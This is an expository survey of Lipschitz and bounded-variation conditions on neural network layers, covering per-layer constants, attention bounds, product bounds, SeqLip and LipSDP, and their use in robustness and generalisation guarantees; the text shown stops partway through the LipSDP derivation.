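# Lipschitz and bounded-variation conditions on neural network layers, and the generalisation and robustness guarantees they give

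## What Lipschitz and variation conditions say about a network

A Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, and a bounded-variation condition limits how much the output changes in total. Both come from nineteenth-century analysis. Machine-learning researchers use them to prove properties of neural networks that testing can only check on a sample of inputs. The main questions are whether a small change to an input can flip the network's prediction, and whether a network that makes few errors on its training data will also make few on new data.

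A feedforward network, the kind that most of these proofs concern, is a chain of simple functions. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use, a network with k layers computes

f(x) = Tₖ(ρ(Tₖ₋₁( … ρ(T₁(x)) … ))).

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each Tᵢ is an affine map, Tᵢ(z) = Mᵢz + bᵢ, where Mᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector. Training adjusts both. The activation function ρ, applied between the affine maps, is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of this fixed function are called the network's activations and depend on the input. Convolutional layers, commonly used for images, fit the same scheme, since a convolution is multiplication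 by a matrix with many repeated entries.

A classification network produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) follows this convention, as does nearly all work on the subject.

### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that

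‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The bars stand for Euclidean length unless the text names another. With L = 5, two images at distance 0.1 have score vectors at most 0.5 apart. For a single affine map, L is the spectral norm of the matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of inputs, including images that no camera would produce. Some functions have no global constant. For example, x² becomes steeper without limit as x grows, so no single L works on the whole line, although L = 2 works between −1 and 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the same problem affects transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their standard self-attention layer computes each element's output from the whole sequence, and its steepness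 grows with the size of its inputs, so it has no global constant, though it does have one inside a ball of fixed radius.

That restricted quantity is the local Lipschitz constant, which has the same definition but with x and y confined to a stated region. It matters even for networks that have a global constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that the global constant can be loose and miss a network's local behaviour. One steep region anywhere in the input space determines its value. Whether a small perturbation can flip a particular prediction depends only on how the network behaves in a small ball around that input, so the constant on that ball is the relevant one, though it must be computed separately for every input.

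### Reading the constant off the derivatives

Checking every pair of inputs is infeasible, but the Lipschitz constant can also be expressed using derivatives. The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of partial derivatives, and each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. Its spectral norm is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves from x in the direction that changes the output fastest. On a convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms (strictly, their supremum).

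L equals the largest norm the Jacobian takes at any point. It is at least the norm at each point, because for two inputs very close to that point, separated in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, the ratio of output distance to input distance can be made as close to the norm as one likes. L is also at most the largest norm, because each short step along the straight line from x to y moves the output by at most that norm times the length of the step, and the step lengths add up to ‖x − y‖.

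The second half requires the line to stay inside the domain. Take a function defined only between 0 and 1, where it equals 0, and between 1.1 and 2, where it equals 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere in the domain, yet inputs on either side of the gap give ratios close to 10. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, state their version of the formula for any open set, which this example contradicts. Luo and colleagues require the set to be convex. The balls and boxes used in practice are convex, so the error has little practical effect.

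ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a ReLU network may have no Jacobian at some inputs. The standard solution is to use Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at such an input is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points. *LipBaB* (2021) shows that the largest norm can be found from the Jacobians at smooth points alone, because a norm is a convex function and so an average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them.

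A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and on each piece its Jacobian is a fixed product of the weight matrices, with the rows of switched-off units set to zero. For example, the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has two inputs and two hidden units. Where both units are on, the gradient is (0, 2), of length 2. Where only the first is on, it is (1, 1), and where only the second is on, it is (−1, 1), each of length about 1.41. Where both are off, it is zero. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these lengths, 2. This network has only four pieces to check, but the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every hidden unit.

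Software can also compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the derivative of ReLU there to zero. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur in networks whose kinks meet only in a generic way, and that the weight settings that violate this condition have measure zero.

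A function's Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance between inputs. Let s(x) be the sum of the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 image. In Euclidean distance, its Lipschitz constant is √784 = 28. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the constant is 784, because all the pixels can change by that amount in the same direction. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the constant is 1. A Lipschitz constant is therefore of little use without a stated norm, and comparing constants that use different norms is of little use too.

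### Total variation

Total variation is another measure of roughness. For a function f of one variable on an interval, it is the sum of all the rises and falls, defined as the supremum of Σ|f(tᵢ) − f(tᵢ₋₁)| over all choices of points t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ in the interval. If f has a continuous derivative, its total variation is the integral of |f′|, while its Lipschitz constant is the maximum of |f′|.

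On the unit interval, the Lipschitz condition is stronger than bounded variation. If f has Lipschitz constant L, each difference |f(tᵢ) − f(tᵢ₋₁)| is at most L times the gap between the two points, and the gaps add up to at most 1, so the total variation is at most L. But a bound on the total variation does not bound the Lipschitz constant. A ramp that stays at 0 until 0.5, climbs linearly to 1 at 0.501 and stays there has total variation 1, the same as the straight line f(x) = x, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. If the ramp's width shrinks to zero, it becomes a jump, which still has total variation 1 but has no Lipschitz constant.

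A good classifier may well look like this ramp, flat over most of its inputs and steep at the boundary between two classes. The steepness matters for an input next to the boundary, because a shift of 0.001 can change the output from 0 to 1. It matters much less for an average over many inputs, because about one in a thousand lands on the ramp if they are spread evenly over the interval. Robustness therefore calls for a Lipschitz constant, while a bound on variation may be enough for a statement about average error.

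A function of several inputs has no single path along which to add up rises and falls, and mathematicians have proposed several extensions of variation that are not equivalent. Later sections use two of them: Hardy–Krause variation, which adds up changes along every combination of coordinates, and second-order total variation, which measures how much the slope changes.

### Margin, generalisation gap and vacuous bounds

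Unlike either condition, the margin depends on which class is correct. On a labelled example, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right, and a large margin means that the scores would have to change a lot before the prediction changed.

A robustness guarantee depends on the size of the margins relative to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by ten makes the margins and the Lipschitz constant ten times as large but leaves every prediction unchanged. A small constant alone therefore does not show that a network is robust, since shrinking the scores is enough to produce one.

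The central quantity for the second question is the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. The loss can be any measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A network with 2% error in training and 5% on new data has a gap of three percentage points. Luo and colleagues, like most of the literature, assume that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and take the expectation over that same distribution. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of a change in conditions after training, such as a new camera.

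Only the training loss is directly observable, so theorists try to find an upper bound on the gap between it and the expected loss on new data. A bound is called vacuous if it is correct but too loose to be useful, such as an error rate of at most 300%, which holds for every classifier.

### How the interest began

The use of Lipschitz constants to study the fragility of networks goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that accurate image classifiers change their predictions under perturbations too slight for a person to notice. Inputs perturbed this way are now called adversarial examples. The same perturbation could also cause a second network, trained on a different part of the data, to misclassify the image, so the effect was hard to attribute to a chance result of one training run.

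Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiplied the bounds to see how much instability a network's structure permits. If the first layer stretches a perturbation at most 2.75 times and the second at most 10 times, together they stretch it at most 27.5 times. Scaman and Virmaux know of no earlier upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

For the image classifier AlexNet, the Lipschitz bounds on the eight layers with trained weights were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. No bound exceeds 11, but their product is about 793,000, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation layers. By that figure, an input perturbation of length 0.001 could change the output by as much as 793.

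As the 2013 paper acknowledges, small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist, because there may be no perturbation that every layer stretches by the maximum amount. The paper also suggests penalising large layer bounds during training. *Parseval Networks* (2017) developed this idea by keeping the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer small.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples was the networks' linear character. Earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. A linear function can have a large Lipschitz constant when it has many inputs. For example, if every pixel in a 784-pixel image increases by 0.01, which hardly anyone would see, the sum of the pixels increases by 7.84.

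### Roughness multiplied by a distance

The proofs in the rest of the subject all multiply a measure of a function's roughness by a distance to get an upper bound on how much some output or average can change. For robustness, the measure is a Lipschitz constant and the distance is between the original input and the perturbed one. For generalisation, the distance may be between the training sample and the distribution it was drawn from, or between two networks with slightly different weights.

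Numerical integration offers the cleanest statement of the plan. There the task is to estimate the average of a function from its values at finitely many points, and Hickernell (2017), in *The Trio Identity for Quasi-Monte Carlo Error*, gives the bound as

error ≤ variation of the function × discrepancy of the points.

Discrepancy is a distance between the sample and the true distribution. One common version compares, for each box, the share of points that fall in the box with the box's true probability. If the function is the loss and the points are the training examples, the error is the size of the generalisation gap. Discrepancy does not depend on the function, so the bound also covers a function chosen after seeing the points, as happens in training.

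Either factor can make the bound vacuous. For n independent, uniformly distributed points in a d-dimensional cube, Hickernell gives the mean squared discrepancy, in one standard version, as ((3/2)ᵈ − (4/3)ᵈ)/n. This is about 40/n in ten dimensions and about 4 × 10¹⁷/n in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the bound is therefore vacuous for any realistic sample unless the function is almost constant. Even a small image has more dimensions than that, since it has several hundred pixels.

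The product of the variation and the discrepancy is also a worst-case bound on the error. Hickernell turns the inequality into an equation by adding a third factor, the confounding, which lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the function's bumps line up with the gaps in the sample. The bound sets this factor to 1, so if the alignment is weak, the bound can be many times larger than the actual error, even when the variation and the discrepancy are known exactly.

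## The Lipschitz constant of each kind of layer

The Lipschitz constants of most layers follow from a formula or a short computation. Multiplying these constants gives a bound for the whole network, as in the AlexNet example. An error in any one of them carries over into the product, so it matters whether a method returns the exact constant, an upper bound or only an estimate. Self-attention, which has only local constants, is harder than the other layers.

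### Dense layers

A dense layer is an affine map whose weight matrix W can have any entries. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the maximum of ‖Wx‖ over all vectors x of length 1. This norm equals the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. Computing it directly for an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations.

Power iteration is cheaper:

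1. Choose a random vector b of length 1.
2. Multiply b by W and then by Wᵀ.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it b again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return ‖Wb‖.

Each round takes on the order of n² operations. Multiplying by WᵀW scales the part of b along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others. The error in direction shrinks each round by the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest.

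For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, power iteration started halfway between the two axes gives an estimate of 1.58 at the start, 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two. The estimate cannot exceed 2, because it is ‖Wb‖ for one unit vector b, and the spectral norm is the maximum over all unit vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) points out that a truncated run therefore gives no upper bound, although five rounds have proved accurate enough for training. A proof needs an upper bound, and small underestimates compound across layers. If the estimate for each of 50 layers is 1% too low, their product is about 40% too low.

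The simplest correction is to use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never below the spectral norm, but for a matrix of rank r it can be √r times too large. In 2023, Blaise Delattre and colleagues proposed a sharper method, Gram iteration, which starts from G₀ = W and repeatedly computes Gₖ₊₁ = GₖᵀGₖ. The singular values of Gₖ are those of W raised to the power 2ᵏ, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the rest and accounts for almost all of the Frobenius norm of Gₖ. The 2ᵏ-th root of that norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W.

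For the same diagonal matrix, the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001, approaching 2 from above. After k rounds, the bound for a matrix of rank r is too large by a factor of at most r to the power 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. At rank 512, this limit is 22.6 at the start, 1.10 after five rounds and 1.003 after ten. Each round multiplies two matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations instead of n², and the program must rescale the entries to prevent overflow. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, so a rigorous certificate must allow for rounding error.

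If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W, which can be computed directly from the matrix entries.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of its input at every position, using the same small array of weights, the kernel, each time. Suppose the input and output each have m channels (numbers per position) on an n × n grid, and the kernel covers k × k positions. The kernel has k²m² weights, but the matrix that represents the whole operation has n²m rows and n²m columns. With 64 channels, a 56 × 56 grid and a 3 × 3 kernel, there are 36,864 weights and the matrix has about 40 billion entries.

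Some early work avoided the large matrix by rearranging the kernel into a matrix with mk² rows and m columns and taking the spectral norm of that. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, note that the result is often quite different from the norm of the operation. The two differ because software carries out a convolution in two steps, as described in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022). It first copies out every k × k window of the input, then multiplies each window by the rearranged kernel. The norm of the rearranged kernel covers only the second step. The first step also increases the Euclidean norm of the data, by a factor of k away from the edges, because each value there appears in k² windows.

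The true norm can therefore be up to k times the norm of the rearranged kernel. A single-channel 3 × 3 kernel with every weight equal to 1 reaches this factor. Its rearranged norm is √9 = 3, but it makes an image of constant brightness nine times as bright, except at the edges.

Power iteration can estimate the norm of the full operation without building its matrix W. *Fantastic Four* (2019) describes how to do this by replacing multiplication by W with an ordinary convolution and multiplication by Wᵀ with a transposed convolution. Stopping the iteration early still underestimates the norm.

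Sedghi, Gupta and Long's method gives every singular value exactly, under two assumptions. The kernel moves one position at a time, and the image wraps around, so that a window running off the right edge continues from the left. Such a convolution turns a wave pattern into another wave of the same frequency, so the frequencies do not mix and each can be treated separately. The method has three steps:

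1. For each pair of an input and an output channel, pad the k × k filter with zeros to n × n and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. For each of the n² frequencies, collect the m² transformed values into an m × m matrix.
3. Compute the singular values of these n² small matrices. Together they are the singular values of the layer, and the largest is its Lipschitz constant.

This method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, against n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix. For the layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, that is about nine million times fewer, ignoring constant factors. A graphics processor can also decompose the small matrices in parallel. When Sedghi and colleagues limited the singular values of one image classifier at every training step, 10,000 batches took 11,004 seconds with the exact method and 14,490 with the rearranged-kernel approximation. If only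 the largest singular value is needed, Gram iteration can replace the decomposition in step 3 and give an upper bound on that value for each small matrix.

Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, and the wrap-around norm is not always an upper bound on their norm. For the one-dimensional kernel (1, −1) on three positions, the wrap-around norm is √3, about 1.73, while the zero-padded norm is about 1.80. The frequency that this kernel amplifies most is not among the three that fit on the grid. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that the maximum amplification over the continuous range of frequencies, which is 2 in this example, does bound the norm of the zero-padded layer. Running the Fourier method on a grid enlarged by k − 1 positions in each direction also gives an upper bound, because the zero-padded convolution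 is part of the larger wrap-around one.

The same paper gives bounds that take less computation. One uses only the spectral norms of two rearranged kernels, multiplied by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel. This factor is 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel.

### Activation functions

An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately has the same Lipschitz constant as the underlying function of one variable, which is the steepest slope of its graph. Luo and colleagues derived this constant for the common activation functions and checked the results numerically.

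| Activation function | Lipschitz constant | Where the slope is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | all positive inputs |
| Leaky ReLU, slope α below zero | larger of 1 and α | all positive inputs if α < 1 |
| ELU, parameter α | larger of 1 and α | all positive inputs if α < 1 |
| Tanh | 1 | at 0 |
| Softplus | 1 | approached for large inputs |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | at 0 |
| Swish | about 1.10 | near 2.40 |
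| GELU | about 1.13 | at √2, about 1.41 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | two equal scores far above the rest |

Two of these entries correct earlier publications. Scaman and Virmaux gave 1 for the sigmoid, and others gave 1 for softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The old values are valid upper bounds, but loose. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, replacing 1 with 1/4 lowers the product of the layers' constants by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

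GELU and Swish have Lipschitz constants above 1, so assigning them a constant of 1 because they resemble smoothed versions of ReLU gives a false bound. GELU is x multiplied by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density, and the derivative of the slope is φ(x)(2 − x²). The slope therefore peaks at x = √2, where it is about 1.129. Over twelve GELU layers, this multiplies the bound by about 4.3.

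Softmax needs a separate argument because each output depends on every input. If p is the vector of output probabilities, the Jacobian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a unit vector v, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v is the variance of a random variable that takes the value vᵢ with probability pᵢ. A variable whose values span a range r has a variance of at most r²/4, and the entries of a unit vector span a range of at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2. Two classes with probability 1/2 each reach this limit, so the Lipschitz constant of softmax in the Euclidean norm is 1/2.

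### Pooling, normalisation and residual blocks

A pooling layer summarises each window of its input with one number. Max pooling with non-overlapping windows has Lipschitz constant 1, since the maximum of a window changes by no more than the largest change inside it. Overlap raises the constant, because a single input can be the maximum of several windows. With 3 × 3 windows placed two positions apart, one value can belong to four windows, so changing it can change four outputs by the same amount, which gives a constant of √4 = 2. Average pooling over non-overlapping k × k windows has constant 1/k.

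Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each channel, divides by √(s² + ε), where s² is a variance and ε a small positive number, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. In training, μ and s² come from the current batch, so the output for one example also depends on the others. After training they are fixed, and the layer is an affine map whose Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(s² + ε) over the channels. A channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 stretches differences about tenfold. Limiting the norm of the preceding convolution therefore does not by itself limit the Lipschitz constant of the two layers combined, and Sedghi and colleagues report that the learned scales complicate the interaction between the layers.

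Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, is nonlinear because it computes the mean and variance separately from the coordinates of each vector it normalises. Kim and colleagues proved that its Lipschitz constant is at most max|γ| · (D² − 2)/(D√ε) for vectors of D coordinates, when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. They describe the bound as loose. With D = 512, γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the bound is about 162,000.

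In Euclidean distance, the bound does not depend on D. The Jacobian is 1/√(s² + ε) times a matrix of norm at most 1, followed by the scaling with γ, so the constant is at most max|γ|/√ε, or about 316 at the same settings. The Jacobian's norm comes close to this value only at vectors whose coordinates are all nearly equal. At a vector with variance 1, the norm is about 1, so the global constant overstates the layer's effect on typical inputs by a factor of several hundred.

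A residual block computes x + φ(x), where x is its input and φ is a branch of the network. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality shows that the block's constant is at most 1 + L. It is also at least 1 − L, because the branch can cancel at most a fraction L of the difference between two inputs. For L = 0.1, the block's constant is therefore between 0.9 and 1.1, but the range widens as L grows. If φ(x) = −x/2, for example, the upper bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5.

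### Why self-attention has no global constant

A self-attention layer takes a sequence of n vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) writes output i as V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ. The weights Pᵢⱼ come from applying softmax to the scores xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ, where A combines the learned query and key matrices, and V is a third learned matrix. The input appears both in the average and in the scores, which are products of inputs.

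Kim and colleagues prove that no finite constant exists by looking at a token equal to zero. All of its scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the tokens. A small change to this token shifts weight towards tokens on one side, and the farther apart the others are, the more this moves the average. With one-dimensional tokens and A = V = 1, the derivative of its output with respect to the token itself is the variance of all the tokens plus 1/n. For the three tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative is 1 at s = 1, about 67 at s = 10 and about 6,667 at s = 100, and it grows without bound as s increases. The result holds for every standard choice of norm, and adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not in general make the constant finite.

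Kim and colleagues also proposed an alternative, L2 attention, in which the score is minus the squared distance between query and key. A distant token then gets an exponentially small weight, which keeps the weighted variance below about log n in suitably scaled units. The query and key matrices must be the same, because otherwise the constant can again be infinite. The resulting upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows as √n log n in Euclidean distance and as log n in the largest-coordinate distance.

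The change reduced accuracy only slightly on a small character-level language task. With a fixed learning rate, the standard model could be trained with up to 10 layers and reached its best test loss, 1.017, at eight layers. The L2 version trained stably at 18 layers, the deepest model that fitted on one graphics processor, and reached a loss of 1.008 at 12 layers. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) reviews another alternative, scaled cosine similarity attention, which rescales queries and keys to a fixed length before comparing them.

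### Local bounds for self-attention

The local constant of standard attention depends on R, an upper limit on the length of every token. In most transformers the normalisation layers enforce such a limit, and their learned parameters determine R. With γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalisation produces tokens of length at most √D, about 28 for D = 768.

An early bound by Hu and colleagues contains the factor n(n + 1) multiplied by the squared length of the whole input. That squared length is itself as large as nR² when every token has length R, so the bound grows as n³R². Castin and colleagues reduced the dependence on sequence length to a square root. Their bound, valid for all inputs whose tokens have length at most R, is

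√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

The bound on the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer grows as √n for fixed R and as R² for large R. With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, n = 512 and R² = 768, it is about 60,000 for one layer.

A second bound does not depend on n at all. It treats the tokens as a probability distribution instead of a list, which is called the mean-field view. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) quotes it, from earlier work by Geshkovski and colleagues, as

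‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²).

This bound, however, grows exponentially in R². With ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1 and R = 1, it is about 30 and falls below the √n bound once a sequence has about 60 tokens. At R = 2 it is about 39,000, and the sequence would need nearly eight million tokens. The √n bound is therefore the relevant one for the token norms that normalisation usually produces, unless A is very small. Castin and colleagues show that the exponential growth does occur by constructing distributions that nearly attain it.

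They also measured the norm of the attention Jacobian inside two language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text it grew roughly as the fourth root of n, so a sequence 16 times as long doubled it. On inputs constructed as worst cases it grew as √n, so the same increase in length would quadruple it. The bound therefore grows at the right rate for the worst case but too fast for ordinary text.

For most inputs, the dependence on R is also milder than in the bound. Castin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sequence length and very large R, the norm of the Jacobian is at most a constant times √n, with no dependence on R, except on a set of inputs of measure zero. When the scores are far apart, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes barely affect the weights. The zero token in the proof by Kim and colleagues must be one of the exceptions. An attacker may still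 find inputs near these exceptions, so a certificate must cover them.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, made the bound depend on the attention weights themselves. For an input X, the matrix whose rows are the tokens, they show that the norm of the Jacobian is at most

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ‖M(Pᵢ)‖).

Here P is the matrix of attention weights, Pᵢ is its i-th row, and M(Pᵢ) is the softmax Jacobian for that row. The norm of M(Pᵢ) is at most 1/2. It is also at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row. On a large vision transformer, this second bound exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier estimate based only on the largest weight.

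In the worst case, the new bound grows faster with sequence length than that of Castin and colleagues, because the factor ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², which makes the bound linear in n. But when a token spreads its attention evenly, the norm of M(Pᵢ) is 1/n, which cancels this growth. The norm is zero when a token puts all its attention on one token, and largest when it splits its attention equally between two. On the vision models that Yudin and colleagues tested, their bound was tighter than the earlier ones.

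The bound of Castin and colleagues holds for all tokens of length at most R, so it gives a Lipschitz constant for that region, whereas the bound of Yudin and colleagues holds at a single input. A guarantee for a ball around that input requires the bound's largest value over the ball, because the attention weights can change within it.

Sequence length remains an obstacle for both. In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) judge that the bounds they surveyed, including the one for L2 attention, are vacuous for sequences of thousands of tokens. They list a non-trivial attention layer with Lipschitz constant 1 as an open problem.

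## From layers to the whole network

Szegedy and colleagues could multiply the constants of AlexNet's layers because of a simple rule for functions that feed one another. If f has Lipschitz constant A and g has Lipschitz constant B, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ B · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ B · A · ‖x − y‖,

so the combined function has a constant of at most AB. Repeating the step layer by layer gives the product bound. For ReLU and other activation functions with constant 1, it is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices:

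L ≤ ‖M₁‖ · ‖M₂‖ · … · ‖Mₖ‖.

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm extends the rule to networks with branches. It goes through a program's operations in order. For each operation, it multiplies each input's constant by the largest possible partial derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results. For the function ln(1 + exp(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, with ω positive, AutoLip returns 1 + ω, the function's exact Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues prove that joining the outputs of two branches with constants A and B into one vector gives a constant of at most √(A² + B²).

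### Two networks with a product bound of 2

The product bound is already loose for networks with one input and two hidden units. Consider

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The functions |x| and x both have Lipschitz constant 1. In both networks the first weight matrix is the column (1, −1), which has spectral norm √2. The output matrix is the row (1, 1) for |x| and the row (1, −1) for x, and both rows also have norm √2. The product bound is therefore 2 for both networks.

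In the network for |x|, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants overestimates the network's constant because the first layer's output doesn't change in the direction that the output layer stretches most. Increasing x raises the input of one unit and lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the change is always along (1, −1). The output layer stretches vectors most along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to that. The slope is still 1 or −1 because only one unit is on at a time. If both were on, their contributions would cancel and the slope would be zero.

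The network for x has no such mismatch, because the first layer maps changes in x along (1, −1), which is also the direction the output layer stretches most. If both units were on, the slope would be 2, equal to the product bound. But they are never on together, because one is on only when x is positive and the other only when x is negative.

A stack of k copies of the network for x still computes x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound for the stack is 2ᵏ, which exceeds a million when k = 20.

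The product bound also loses accuracy for larger networks, for the same two reasons. It is exact only if, for some input, every activation layer turns the vector that the previous matrix stretched most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most, without shrinking it. Scaman and Virmaux argue that this rarely happens, because an activation layer can only rescale individual coordinates and the most-stretched directions of successive layers tend not to line up.

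### Why no fast method is exact

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. Their proof uses networks that simply add up their hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

The gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs somewhere in the input space. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of w₁, …, wₙ. Finding that subset amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

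Approximation is also hard, at least when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate or by the sum of the absolute changes. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for these distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1 − c), for any positive c, if the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, holds. Here d is the length of the network's description. Both theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so a method may still do well on trained networks.

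### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's improvement on the product bound, SeqLip, accounts for the mismatch of directions. It replaces the slope of each hidden unit, which depends on the input, with a free number between 0 and 1. For the network for |x|, with free slopes s₁ and s₂, the overall slope is s₁ − s₂, which is at most 1 in absolute value, so SeqLip returns the exact constant. For the network for x, the overall slope is s₁ + s₂, and SeqLip returns 2 because both free slopes can be 1.

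In a deep network, even the problem with free slopes is too large to solve directly. SeqLip therefore cuts the network into pieces, each with one activation layer between two weight matrices, and multiplies the maxima of the pieces. A matrix between two activation layers belongs to two pieces, so SeqLip splits it by giving each piece the square roots of its singular values. For a layer of up to 20 units, a program can try all of the on-off patterns, which number at most about a million. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent instead, in a version they call Greedy SeqLip. Gradient ascent can miss the maximum, so the result may lie below the true constant, although it was within 1% of full SeqLip wherever they could check.

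They also worked out how much SeqLip can lower the bound in an idealised case, where each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates are as often negative as positive and cancel out. An activation layer can switch off all the coordinates with negative products, and the remaining products add up to about 1/π. Each activation layer then lowers the bound by a factor of π, so the four activation layers in a network with five weight matrices lower it by a factor of almost 100.

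SeqLip tightened the bound less on trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33.0, SeqLip gave 21.5 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the values were 19,248, 2,463 and 17.1, so SeqLip's bound was about an eighth of the product bound but still 144 times the grid-search value.

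For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, Greedy SeqLip lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000. The steepest slope that Scaman and Virmaux found in that network was 108. The true constant is probably well above that, because the same search method had underestimated the constant on the two-input networks. For AlexNet, the estimate fell from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. These figures exceed the 2013 product because Scaman and Virmaux used different weights.

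### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that treats all the layers together. It describes each hidden unit by an inequality and searches for the smallest bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that follows from all the inequalities combined.

Take two inputs that differ by a vector Δ. Let dᵢ be the resulting change in the input of hidden unit i, and eᵢ the change in its activation. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so eᵢ lies between 0 and dᵢ. This is the same as saying that

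eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0.

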